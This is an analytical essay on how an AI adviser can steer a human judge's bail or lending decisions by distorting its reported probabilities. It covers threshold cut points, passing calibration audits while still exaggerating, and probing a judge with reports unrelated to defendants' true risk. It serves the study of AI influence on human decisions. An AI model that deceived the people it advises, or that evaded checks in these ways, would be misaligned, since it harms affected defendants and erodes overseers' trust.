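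*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight participants gave to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The table applies these weights to a judge with a prior opinion of 0.4 and an adviser who wants a decision of 0.6.

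| What the description of the adviser suggests | Weight on advice | Decisions within reach | Report needed for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.59 | none on the scale |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Good advice | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.69 | 0.82 |

An adviser with a good reputation needs to exaggerate less and can move the decision further. But exaggeration can damage that reputation. If a lender finds that applicants with reported repayment chances of 94% repay much less often than that, he has reason to lower w. The adviser then has to exaggerate even more to get the same decision, until the reports reach the end of the scale.

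The weights come from people who had already made their own estimates. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining other people's. An adviser might therefore need to exaggerate less with a judge who hasn't yet formed an estimate.

Treating w as fixed is a simplification. Yaniv found that the weight fell as the advice got further from the participant's own opinion. An exaggerated report is usually further from the judge's opinion, so it usually gets less weight. Suppose a judge with h = 0.4 gives advice a weight of 0.5 minus half its distance from his opinion. A report of 0.6 moves him up by 0.08. The effect peaks at 0.125 for a report of 0.9, then falls to 0.12 for a report of 1.

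Whether this happens depends on how fast the weight falls. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) compared two theories in six experiments. One, from research on attitude change, predicts that moderately distant advice moves people most, as in the example just given. The other treats advice like a physical stimulus, which has more effect the stronger it is, though perhaps with diminishing returns. The results favoured the second theory. Participants gave less weight to more distant advice, but still moved further in total. A single adviser who exaggerates more should therefore keep moving the decision further, though each additional step will add less than it would if the weight were constant.

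Schultze and colleagues also found that people gave little weight to advice very close to their own opinion, mainly because they were more likely to keep their original estimate. Such advice made them more confident instead. This is a problem for an adviser who wants a small correction, say from 0.70 to 0.73, because an honest report of 0.73 may only make the judge more confident in 0.70.

A recommendation far from the judge's own opinion is riskier when there are several advisers. In the experiments in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants saw two, four or eight opinions and heavily discounted those far from their own. A judge who has several moderate opinions may discard an exaggerated one.

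Averages can also hide people who don't combine the advice with their own estimate. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people revising an estimate tend to either choose one of the two estimates or average them. Himmelstein (2022) built this into a two-stage model, in which the judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if compromising, how far to move. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But people and studies varied a lot, and in some studies participants declined advice more often than they compromised.

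Suppose a judge whose prior opinion is always 0.4 adopts the recommendation, n, outright in 40% of cases and ignores it in the rest. His average decision is 0.24 + 0.4n, the same as that of the judge who always averages. An adviser who wants a decision of 0.6 and looks only at averages would therefore report 0.9. The average decision would be 0.6, but the judge would decide 0.9 in 40% of cases and 0.4 in the rest. An honest report of 0.6 would have produced the ideal decision in 40% of cases and 0.4 in the rest. If the loss is the squared distance from 0.6, exaggerating raises the expected loss from 0.024 to 0.060. With the judge who always averages, the same exaggeration eliminates the loss.

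When the judge's response varies from case to case, the best report lies in between. If the judge adopts the advice in 20% of cases, ignores it in 30% and gives it a weight of 0.4 in the other half, the report with the smallest expected loss is about 0.69. This report is still exaggerated, but much less than it would be if the judge always gave the advice the average weight of 0.4. Since the adviser can't tell beforehand how the judge will respond, it no longer controls any individual decision. This judge doesn't meet Xu and Dean's definition of control, which requires a function g that gives one answer for each recommendation.

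### Experiments with distorted confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried the approach on people. They estimated how people respond to advice, worked out how to distort the adviser's reported confidence, and then tested the distortion on new participants.

Each participant answered 32 questions of one type, such as which of two periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person's income was high or low. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw advice on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI model. It was right about 80% of the time, and its stated confidence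 roughly matched its accuracy.

Vodrahalli and colleagues analyzed almost 8,000 answers from 246 people and found that participants changed their answer on about half of the questions. They therefore trained two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would change their answer and the other to predict by how much. This structure resembles Himmelstein's, in which a person first decides whether to respond at all and then adjusts.

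Their distortion works on log-odds, as Xu and Dean's does. It multiplies the log-odds of the advice by one number and adds another, always in the direction the advice already favours, so it never reverses a recommendation. For a judge with δ = 1 in the linear-in-log-odds model, the ideal correction multiplies by 1/γ and adds nothing. But the best distortion for the participants added a large amount, so even a slight leaning appeared as fairly confident advice. This makes sense if many people ignore advice that seems uncertain.

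The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the distorted advice. On nearly all the tasks, the distorted advice led to larger gains in accuracy and in confidence in the correct answer. When they used the same distortion with 100 people in Britain, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with the original advice. The difference was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

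The gains depended on the adviser being more accurate than the people it advised. Participants working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, and the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time. American participants gained the most on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. The same boost makes wrong advice more persuasive, and the researchers' model predicted that people would be most likely to change their answers after confidently wrong advice, since most of them had initially leaned toward the correct answer.

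A smaller experiment with the paintings casts doubt on how much the precise distortion mattered. One version showed the same high confidence for every piece of advice, which removed all information about how sure the adviser was. After adjustment for people's initial answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original advice, 28.5 with the learned distortion and 29.1 with constant high confidence. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, so small differences mean little. But the result suggests that much of the benefit came from getting people to take good advice more seriously, and that constant high confidence did this about as well as a distortion fitted to their behaviour. Accuracy also measured only which side of the midpoint an answer fell on, so the experiments support exaggeration as a way of moving people but do not test whether an adviser can bring a judge to a chosen value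 in each case, as full control requires. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, the distortion that helped people was in the opposite direction. The experiment tested what people had learned from an adviser's stated confidence once the adviser was gone. The 300 novice participants looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells with the correct answer shown after each one, then 100 with an AI model's prediction shown instead, and finally 180 with neither.

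Everyone received predictions from the same model, which was about 94% accurate. One group of 100 saw the model's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were therefore usually close to 0 or 1. The third saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the first group became better calibrated: the probabilities they gave came closer to how often they were right. Their calibration error, a squared measure on which 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. All the groups had started out giving probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. The researchers measured this with a linear-in-log-odds model that relates a person's stated probability to the true frequency, where a slope of 1 means the person's certainty is justified. The first group's slope rose from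 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring a small overall bias, this means that cells the group called 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 65% of the time at first and about 77% of the time afterwards.

Participants in the first group seem to have copied the model's general level of caution and applied it to every cell, without learning which cells deserved more doubt. Accuracy improved by about three percentage points in every group, and the other measures gave no sign that the first group had become better than the others at telling difficult cells from easy ones.

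These novices were too extreme in their own judgements, while Xu and Dean's loan manager is too timid in reading someone else's, so they need opposite corrections. Vodrahalli and colleagues also measured answers given with the advice in view, whereas the later experiment measured judgements made without it. An adviser that overstates its confidence could therefore improve decisions made with its advice but leave the judge no better, or even worse, at judging alone. The confident display in the 2026 experiment did not make people more extreme, but *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier research in which working with an AI shifted people's confidence towards the AI's average level and worsened the calibration of the overconfident majority.

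Both the prior opinion h and the response function g may therefore drift as a judge works with an adviser, even if he never suspects that it is steering him or tries to resist. An adviser that had worked out the right exaggeration from last year's record would then have to keep re-estimating it from data that its own exaggerated reports had helped produce.

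## When a threshold extends that control to release or detain

A defendant cares whether he is released, but Xu and Dean proved their result about control for the judge's continuous assessment. They only remarked that "our setting still applies" when a yes-or-no decision comes from applying a threshold to a score. They call controlling a continuous decision the more precise task, though the continuous setting also gives the adviser richer information about the judge and a full range of numbers to report. As future work, they suggest studying an adviser that sees only past yes-or-no decisions and must choose from a fixed list of recommendations.

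Gillis and colleagues make a similar remark and call a formal treatment of binary decisions a natural next step. Their results are about fairness, so extending them to binary decisions would not settle how far an adviser can control a judge. They show that hiding a defendant's group from the algorithm can widen the gap between groups in a biased judge's decisions.

The missing proof is short, but it rests on several premises, and some of them are doubtful in a real court.

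### The argument

Five premises are enough:

1. The recommendation affects the decision only through the judge's underlying judgement, y.
2. The judge releases the defendant exactly when y is at least t, and t is fixed.
3. The adviser may report any n from 0 to 1.
4. In the case at hand, some reports bring y to t or above, and others leave it below t.
5. The adviser knows which reports do which.

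An adviser who wants the defendant released then sends a report that makes y at least t, and one who wants him detained sends a report that makes y less than t. The reasoning is the same as in the proof for continuous decisions, except that y has to fall within a range instead of equaling an exact value.

Xu and Dean's remark is easiest to defend when the adviser has full control over y and agrees with the judge about the threshold. The adviser can then move y to the ideal decision, m, in every case, and the judge's threshold turns each m into the right answer, release or detain. But an adviser who cares only about that answer needs much less control over y.

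If y rises with n, a single cut point, n*, separates the reports that lead to release from those that lead to detention. For a judge who follows the linear-in-log-odds model, it is

odds(n*) = (odds(t)/δ)^(1/γ).

This is the earlier formula for steering, with t as the target. The adviser needs to know only one number for each combination of facts that the judge sees, rather than how the judge responds to every possible report.

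### A cut point of 0.9

Neither paper works through a binary case, so suppose the bail judge, whose threshold is 0.75, reads probabilities as Xu and Dean's loan manager does, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 1. He then perceives the odds as the square root of the reported odds. His threshold of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, so the reported odds must be 9, a probability of 0.9, for him to reach it.

A defendant with a 0.8 chance of complying should be released. If the adviser reports 0.8, the judge arrives at 0.67 and detains him. The judge releases him if the adviser reports 0.9 or more. The table shows the same calculation for five defendants.

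| True probability, m | y after an honest report | Judge's decision | Report that brings y to m | Reports that give the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | detain | 0.69 | below 0.90 |
| 0.73 | 0.62 | detain | 0.88 | below 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | detain (wrong) | 0.94 | 0.90 or more |
| 0.88 | 0.73 | detain (wrong) | 0.98 | 0.90 or more |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | release | 0.997 | 0.90 or more |

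An honest report leads to the wrong decision only for defendants between 0.75 and 0.9. Below 0.75, the judge would detain them even without his distortion. From 0.9 up, even his muted reading of the report reaches the threshold, so he releases them. An adviser who wants y to equal m has to exaggerate in all five cases, but one who wants the right decision has to do so in only two.

The size of the problem depends on where the threshold is. This judge reads a report of 0.5 correctly, so if his threshold were 0.5, honest reports would always lead to the right decision, however badly he misread the rest of the scale. With a threshold of 0.4, his cut point would be 0.31, so honest reports would lead him to release defendants between 0.31 and 0.4 who should stay in jail. To prevent this, the adviser would have to understate their chances.

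Cut points also differ between groups. If Xu and Dean's judge who is more lenient to women has the same threshold of 0.75, his cut point is about 0.88 for a woman and 0.97 for a man. If the adviser reports 0.9 for a woman and a man who are equally reliable, the judge releases the woman and detains the man. An adviser who wants both released can report 0.98 for each, whereas equal treatment required unequal scores when the same judge was setting a continuous decision.

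### Reaching a side without reaching the point

An adviser can sometimes control the decision without controlling the assessment. Suppose a judge's y stays between 0.2 and 0.6 whatever the adviser reports, so no report can bring it to 0.8. If the judge's threshold is 0.5, some reports still lead him to release and others to detain, so the adviser decides who is released. When a defendant's chance of complying is 0.8, the judge will underestimate it, but he will still release the defendant if the report moves y above 0.5.

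An adviser can also have full control over y but not over the decision to release or detain. Suppose the judge's range ends at 0.74 and his threshold is 0.75, while the adviser's ideal values for a group of defendants run from 0.3 to 0.74. The adviser has full control over y in Xu and Dean's sense, because it can produce all of its ideal values. If its threshold is also 0.75, its ideal decision is to detain everyone in this group, which is what the judge does. But if its threshold is 0.70, it can't get the judge to release the defendants whose ideal values are between 0.70 and 0.74.

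Different thresholds can lead to a decision the adviser considers wrong even when the judge's range has no limit. Suppose the adviser would release anyone at 0.70 or above, the judge requires at least 0.75, and a defendant is at 0.72. If the adviser steers y to exactly 0.72, the judge shares its estimate but still detains the defendant. To get a release, the adviser has to make the judge believe the defendant's chance of complying is at least 0.75, which neither of them would accept if they knew the facts.

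Exaggerating for this defendant is also a different kind of act from exaggerating for the one at 0.8, although the recommendation looks the same in both cases. The judge misread the report on the man at 0.8, and the exaggeration led him to the decision he would have wanted to make had he seen the risk clearly. At 0.72 there is no misreading to correct, and the adviser is replacing the judge's view of how bad the two mistakes are with its own. A threshold of 0.75 means that a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, while a threshold of 0.70 means that it is about 2.3 times as bad.

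An adviser may also control a yes-or-no decision in only one direction. When the threshold for release is high, the adviser can bring about detention more easily than release. Suppose a judge's threshold is 0.75, and he gives the recommendation a weight of 0.4 and his prior opinion, h, a weight of 0.6. A report of 0 leaves him at 0.6 or below for any h, so the adviser can always get a detention. A report of 1 gets a release only if h is at least 0.58. If the recommendation's weight is instead 0.48, the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis when the description of the adviser suggested good advice, h needs to be at least 0.52.

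### How much precision the adviser needs

To bring the loan manager's y to 0.8, the adviser has to report 0.94. If it reports 0.92 or 0.96 instead, y is about 0.77 or 0.83, and a lender who sets an interest rate from y would charge the wrong rate. The bail judge releases the defendant at all three reports. An error of 0.02 changes his decision only if it moves the report across the cut point, as when the adviser means to report 0.9 but reports 0.88, which leaves y at 0.73.

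The adviser can protect itself against a wrong estimate of γ by overshooting. Suppose it thinks γ is 0.5 and reports exactly 0.9, but γ is really 0.4. The judge arrives at 0.71 and detains the defendant. A report of 0.98 would have secured release for any γ of about 0.29 or more. Overshooting offers no such protection when the decision is continuous, because each γ calls for a different report and overshooting is as much an error as undershooting.

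For the same reason, rounding to whole percentages does less harm. The adviser can still get a yes from the bail judge with any of ten reports short of certainty, from 90 to 99 percent. In principle, the adviser needs only one available report on each side of the cut point.

An adviser who only needs a person's answer to land on the right side of a threshold also gains little from finely fitting the distortion in the advice. This may be why constant high confidence worked about as well as fitted confidence in the small experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which in effect measured accuracy with a threshold of 0.5.

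### A threshold that moves

A judge's threshold may change from day to day, for example because the jail has more free beds or the judge is tired. Gillis and colleagues call people's inconsistency in seemingly similar cases a fundamental problem in modeling human decisions, but they leave it out of their own model.

Suppose the bail judge's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, and the adviser can't tell where it is today. The cut point then varies from about 0.84 to 0.94. A report of 0.90 frees the defendant on half the days, and a report of 0.95 frees him every day. The adviser has to exaggerate more than before but keeps full control.

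The adviser loses full control if the threshold has no firm upper limit. If t follows a bell curve around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a report of 0.94 succeeds on about 83 days in 100 and a report of 0.97 on about 98. No report short of certainty succeeds every day. The problem is worse if the judge's range is limited. If y never goes above 0.76 and the threshold varies evenly between 0.70 and 0.80, the adviser can achieve at most a 60% chance of release. In these cases the adviser controls only the probability of a decision.

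The recommendation can also move the threshold. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who fears blame for overruling the algorithm wants more assurance before releasing someone it recommended detaining. This violates the premise that the recommendation affects the decision only through y. The argument can still hold, because the judge now releases when y is at least the threshold for that recommendation, and the adviser still needs only one report that meets this condition and one that does not. If the threshold shifts in favour of the recommended decision, the adviser has more control, because the judge may follow advice that did not convince him. But the adviser can no longer work out the cut point from the judge's beliefs alone.

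### What only the judge knows

Private information causes a deeper problem, because it can make the adviser's goal wrong. Suppose the judge notices a sign in the courtroom that the adviser can't see. A good sign doubles the odds that the defendant will comply, and a bad sign halves them. The defendant at 0.8 has odds of 4 on the adviser's information. A good sign raises his odds to 8, a probability of 0.89, and a bad sign lowers them to 2, a probability of 0.67. The judge should release him after a good sign and detain him after a bad one.

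Suppose the judge again takes the square root of the reported odds but gives his own observation its full weight. If the adviser reports 0.94, the judge starts from odds of about 4. He ends at 0.89 after a good sign and correctly releases the man, or at 0.66 after a bad sign and correctly detains him. If the adviser reports 0.98 to be safe, the judge starts from odds of 7. He then ends at 0.78 even after a bad sign, and releases a man he should have detained.

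So overshooting, which was harmless when the adviser knew everything, now overrides the judge's own knowledge. The adviser does best to bring the judge to the value the adviser's evidence supports and let him adjust from there. Precision therefore matters again when the judge has private information, even though the decision is still yes or no.

An honest report of 0.8 would also have led to the right decisions about this defendant. But an honest report of 0.9 for another defendant would lead to the wrong decision after a bad sign. His odds would fall from 9 to 4.5, which is still good enough for release, but the judge would turn the report into odds of 3, halve them to 1.5 and detain him.

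Correcting the judge's reading of the scale does not always solve the problem. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) considers yes-or-no decisions by people who have their own confidence in each case. It proves that, for many ways of valuing outcomes, in some situations a rational decision-maker can never decide optimally using an algorithm's calibrated confidence values.

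A small example suggests how this can happen. Suppose 70% of the defendants the adviser scores at 0.7 comply, as do 80% of those it scores at 0.8, so its scores are calibrated. Half of each group impresses the judge. Among defendants scored at 0.7, 90% of those who impress him comply, and 50% of the rest do. Among defendants scored at 0.8, 70% of those who impress him comply, and 90% of the rest do. With a threshold of 0.75, he should release the defendants who impress him if their score is 0.7 but detain them if it is 0.8. A judge whose y rises with the score, as it does in every model of steering above, would not do that. Stretching or shifting the scores can't fix this, because the adviser has grouped people in a way that conflicts with what the judge sees.

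The paper also shows that a rational decision-maker can decide optimally if the algorithm's confidence values are "human-aligned", meaning that they fit the decision-maker's own confidence in a particular way. A comparison across four tasks in which a classifier helped people make yes-or-no judgements was consistent with this, since people made better decisions when the classifier's confidence was human-aligned. An adviser who wants this alignment has to know something about the judge's private impressions, which Xu and Dean assume away.

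### When someone checks the reports

The adviser may not be free to report any number. A court could compare the reported probabilities with what happened afterwards and replace a tool that was too inaccurate. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies an adviser under such a limit. The person being advised takes the predictions at face value, and the average gap between each prediction and the true rate among the cases that receive it cannot exceed a fixed amount.

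They work out how an adviser with its own interests should use this allowance. In their main case, where the adviser's payoff depends only on how the person responds to the prediction, the adviser overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and reports those in the middle accurately. Machine-learning systems often make similar errors without anyone intending it.

Measured by the same kind of allowance, controlling a decision takes much less misreporting than controlling an assessment. In the bail example with a cut point of 0.9, suppose defendants' true chances of complying are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. To bring y to m for every defendant, the adviser has to overstate their chances by about 0.097 on average. To get only the decisions right, it can report 0.9 for the 30% of defendants between 0.75 and 0.9 and the true chance for everyone else, which lowers the average error to 0.0225.

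The adviser can do better still by reporting 0.9 for everyone at 0.75 or above, including people whose true figure is above 0.9. These defendants comply 87.5% of the time on average, so the report is 0.025 too high, and it applies to half of all defendants. The average error over everyone is therefore 0.0125, about an eighth of what full control over y requires. No scheme that gets every decision right can have a smaller average error. The exaggeration is hard to detect because the check compares a report with the average result among everyone who gets it, and the highly reliable defendants raise that average.

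In that scheme, everyone who should go home receives the same number, so the number is effectively a yes-or-no recommendation. Feng and Tang likewise show how to recast their adviser's problem as choosing which action to recommend. Two messages may therefore be enough for an adviser facing a judge with two options, provided the adviser can choose how strong each message is.

### Only two recommendations

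An adviser whose form allows only "release" or "detain" has no such choice, because the judge decides what score "release" stands for. Suppose the judge who is more lenient to women treats it as a score of 0.9. That is enough for a woman, whose cut point is 0.88, but not for a man, whose cut point is 0.97. An adviser with a full scale would raise the man's score to 0.98, but an adviser limited to two words can't make a recommendation more favourable than "release".

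The same limit applies to a judge who follows advice some of the time. Suppose he follows 70% of recommendations and ignores the rest. If the adviser recommends release for 100 defendants whom he would otherwise detain, he releases about 70. The adviser can't get the other 30 released by recommending release more strongly.

Another judge always gives a continuous recommendation a weight of 70% and his prior opinion 30%, and he releases a defendant if the result is at least 0.75. If his prior opinion is 0.4, an honest report of 0.78 moves him to 0.67, so he detains the defendant. A report of 0.94 would move him to 0.78, and any report of 0.9 or more is enough for release. The adviser can offset the weight on the judge's prior opinion by inflating its report, unless it would need a report above 1, the top of the scale. That happens when his prior opinion is below 0.17.

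"Seventy per cent adherence" could describe a judge who averages the advice with a prior assessment or one who sometimes follows advice and sometimes ignores it. The adviser can get the first judge to release everyone whose prior assessment is not too unfavourable for the advice to outweigh. With the second judge, the adviser fails in about 30 cases in 100 and cannot know beforehand which ones.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, ask how an adviser should adjust its recommendations to someone who follows only some of them. They describe what the person actually does as

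θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy,

where θ, the adherence level, runs from 0 to 1. For a judge who either follows a recommendation or ignores it, θ is the chance that he follows it. The model says nothing about why he departs from the advice. The rate can be low in practice: in one field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which cost their firm 5.8% of its profitability.

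For separate one-off decisions, they find that partial adherence reduces the benefit of advice but does not change which advice is best. In the bail example, the expected loss for the defendant at 0.78 is 0.66 from release and 0.78 from detention. If the judge would have detained him and follows 70% of recommendations, recommending release gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.70. The second term is the same whatever the adviser recommends, so the adviser should recommend the action with the lower expected loss. Recommending release reduces the expected loss by 0.084, compared with 0.12 if the judge always followed the advice.

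This result depends on θ staying the same whatever the adviser reports. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the share of answers that people changed ranged from 35% for sarcasm to 56% for cities, and the researchers' model predicted more changes when correct advice looked more confident. Unlike an adviser limited to two words, an adviser with a full scale can therefore make a person more likely to respond at all and move him further when he does.

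A recommendation that names an action can still be adjusted when there are more than two options. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order. Researchers identified the orders for which workers were more likely than not to overrule the algorithm, and changed the recommended box size. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Because boxes come in several sizes, the researchers could recommend another one that workers would accept.

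### When one decision leads to another

When decisions come in sequence, the advice itself should depend on how often the person follows it. In an example by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the adviser recommends a new first step that helps only if the person also takes the right second step. In the illustrative figures, the person's usual practice has a value of 0.50, and following all the advice raises it to 0.55. If the person follows each recommendation with a probability of 0.7, the value falls to about 0.33, because they often take the new first step and then fall back on a bad habit at the second. The adviser does best to recommend the person's usual practice unless the person follows advice more than 90% of the time.

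In bail decisions, for example, an adviser might recommend supervised release, expecting the judge to respond to a first missed check-in with a warning. If the judge accepts the supervision but then jails the defendant for missing the check-in, the court has paid for both supervision and jail. An adviser who expects the judge to do this may do better to recommend plain release or detention at the start, even if supervised release would be best with a judge who followed all of the adviser's recommendations. Decisions about different defendants can also affect each other, for instance when the defendants compete for the same beds.

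Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can cause arbitrarily large losses in sequences like these, and that advice designed for the true θ never does worse than the person's usual practice. If θ is close enough to 1, the best advice is the same as for someone who always complies. In their simulation of when to repair a machine, this held when θ was about 0.88 or higher. At lower values, advice that assumed full compliance produced up to 13% less value than the best advice.

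An adviser has to know θ to use this method. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns how often a person follows its advice while advising him. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a third message, saying nothing, so that the machine gives advice only at the moments that matter most. In a single bail decision, this option would not help free the defendants whom the judge keeps in jail against advice, because a judge who gets no advice does what he would have done anyway.

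## What a yes-or-no decision hides about the person who made it

An adviser who wants to learn how a judge responds to advice may have only a court file that lists each recommendation and the judge's decision. If the judge is consistent, each entry shows whether the recommendation was above or below his cut point for that kind of defendant, but judges who think very differently can have the same cut point.

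### Three judges who release the same people

The three judges in the table follow the linear-in-log-odds model. Each releases a defendant from one particular group if the adviser reports at least a 0.9 chance of compliance.

| Judge | γ | δ | Threshold, t | y after a report of 0.8 | y after a report of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
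| Biased | 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The distorting bail judge reads a report of 0.9 as 0.75. The strict judge takes the report at face value, but his threshold of 0.9 means he regards a harmful release as nine times as bad as a needless detention. The biased judge has the ordinary threshold and understands probabilities, but he divides the odds by three for anyone in this group, so he also treats a report of 0.9 as 0.75.

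Given the same defendants and reports, all three judges would release the same people, so an observer could not tell them apart by their decisions, even after years of watching. A cut point of 0.9, or odds of 9, implies only that odds(t) = δ × 9^γ, which is one equation with three unknowns (t, δ and γ).

An adviser who only wants the right people released needs to know just the judge's cut point, but a chief judge who wants to improve the court also needs to know the reason for it. Training in how to read probabilities might help the distorting judge. The biased judge may be breaking the law. The strict judge has made no factual error, and whether he is too strict depends on how bad one thinks it is to wrongly release someone compared with wrongly detaining them.

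Comparing groups can show unequal treatment but not its cause. If the biased judge releases people from other groups at 0.75, an observer can see that he treats this group worse, but not whether he underestimates its members or demands more assurance from them. A judge who read every report correctly but used a threshold of 0.9 for this group and 0.75 for the others would leave the same record.

The old cut point is also a poor predictor of how a judge will respond when the task changes. Suppose a new law sets the threshold at 0.6 and all three judges obey it. The cut point falls to 0.69 for the distorting judge, 0.60 for the strict judge and 0.82 for the biased judge. Suppose instead that the court asks each judge for a continuous assessment. For that assessment to be 0.8, the adviser has to report 0.94 to the distorting judge, 0.80 to the strict judge and 0.92 to the biased judge.

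An observer who knew their old thresholds could use the new law to tell the judges apart. For the distorting judge, the odds at the threshold fall by a factor of 2 and the odds at the cut point by a factor of 4, so 4^γ = 2 and γ = 0.5. But an observer who wrongly assumed that the strict judge had also started from 0.75 would calculate a γ of about 0.39 and conclude that that judge badly misreads probabilities.

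### Searching for the cut point

An adviser that is free to choose its recommendations can find a judge's cut point quickly by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It reports 0.5 for one defendant. If the judge detains him, the cut point is above 0.5, so the adviser reports 0.75 for the next defendant who looks the same to the judge, and so on. With a cut point of 0.9, the reports are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938, 0.906, 0.891 and 0.898. The judge releases the fourth and fifth defendants and detains the others, so the cut point lies between 0.898 and 0.906. Seven halvings always leave an interval of width 1/128, which is less than 0.01.

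The seven defendants bear the harm of this experiment, because the reports about them are unrelated to their true chances of complying. The adviser also has to repeat the search for every combination of features the judge sees. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, which require over 7,000 cases unless the adviser knows enough about the response function to apply what it learns about one combination to another. A single inconsistent decision can also ruin the search. If the judge has a bad day and detains the fourth defendant, the adviser will search only above 0.938 from then on, even if the judge's later decisions are consistent.

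An adviser who has always been truthful learns less about the judge's cut point, because honest reports must match the defendants' true chances. Suppose the judge has detained similar defendants at 0.62, 0.71 and 0.84, and released others at 0.93 and 0.97. The cut point is between 0.84 and 0.93, and another hundred defendants at 0.7 would not narrow the range. Even if honest reports were spread evenly over the scale, the adviser would need about 200 to get the average gap around the cut point down to 0.01. If nobody in the group had a true chance above 0.85, the adviser would see only detentions and couldn't tell whether any report would have led to release. In Xu and Dean's model, two different honest reports about similar people can be enough when decisions are continuous.

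An adviser can often still steer the judge's decisions even if it can only place the threshold within a wide range. Past reports of 0.93 led to release and 0.84 to detention, so the adviser can use those two scores for every similar defendant. Without the exact threshold, it exaggerates a little more than necessary, which matters mainly if someone checks the reports or the judge has private information.

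### When the judge's assessment varies

Judges are not perfectly consistent. Suppose that, for one kind of defendant and one report, a judge's y varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, σ. The adviser has to estimate the average, μ. If it could observe y in N cases, the variance of its estimate would be σ²/N. But when it sees only the decisions, it has to infer μ from the share of defendants the judge releases.

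Let z = (μ − t)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the judge's average and his threshold. He releases a defendant with probability Φ, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. The share of releases in N cases therefore has a variance of Φ(1 − Φ)/N. A small rise in μ raises the release probability by φ/σ times as much, where φ is the height of the curve at z. To turn an error in the share into an error in μ, the adviser divides by this slope, which gives its estimate a variance of σ²Φ(1 − Φ)/(Nφ²). Dividing σ²/N by that figure gives the fraction of the information that the adviser keeps:

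φ² / (Φ(1 − Φ)).

| Distance between average and threshold | Share released, if the average is above | Information kept | Decisions needed to match 100 recorded judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| one standard deviation | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| two standard deviations | 98% | 13% | 763 |

With a threshold of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the judge gives defendants in the last row an average score of 0.85. He releases nearly all of them, so the adviser learns little from another release. It learns most from defendants whom the judge is about equally likely to release or detain.

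The same loss occurs when researchers divide a continuous measurement into two groups, such as high and low blood pressure. If two variables have a joint normal distribution and a researcher splits one of them at its median, their correlation falls to about 80% of its original size, and the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, falls to about 64%. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1983 that such a split was equivalent to discarding at least a third of the sample. A researcher can avoid the loss by keeping the original measurements, but an adviser can't recover y if nobody recorded it.

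The formula also assumes that the adviser knows σ. Without σ, a release rate of 84% shows only that the judge's average is one standard deviation above his threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the average could be 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

Economists who study choices between two options usually assume that a person has a hidden score for an option, part of it random, and says yes if the score is above zero. Doubling the whole score, including the random part, changes none of the choices, so nobody can recover its scale from the choices alone.

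In work published in 1975 and 1985, the economist Charles Manski showed how much a researcher can learn without knowing the distribution of the random part. His method looks for the rule that classifies the most choices correctly. It assumes little more than that the random part is as likely to push a person towards yes as towards no, and it can recover the relative weights that people give to different factors. But Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with about four times as many when the distribution is known.

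Noise doesn't help an observer separate the three judges either. He can now see how steeply the release rate rises with the report, but that steepness depends on γ divided by the size of the noise. If the log-odds of the distorting judge's assessments have a standard deviation of 0.3, and those of the other two judges 0.6, all three release about 9% of the defendants reported at 0.8, half of those at 0.9 and 89% of those at 0.95.

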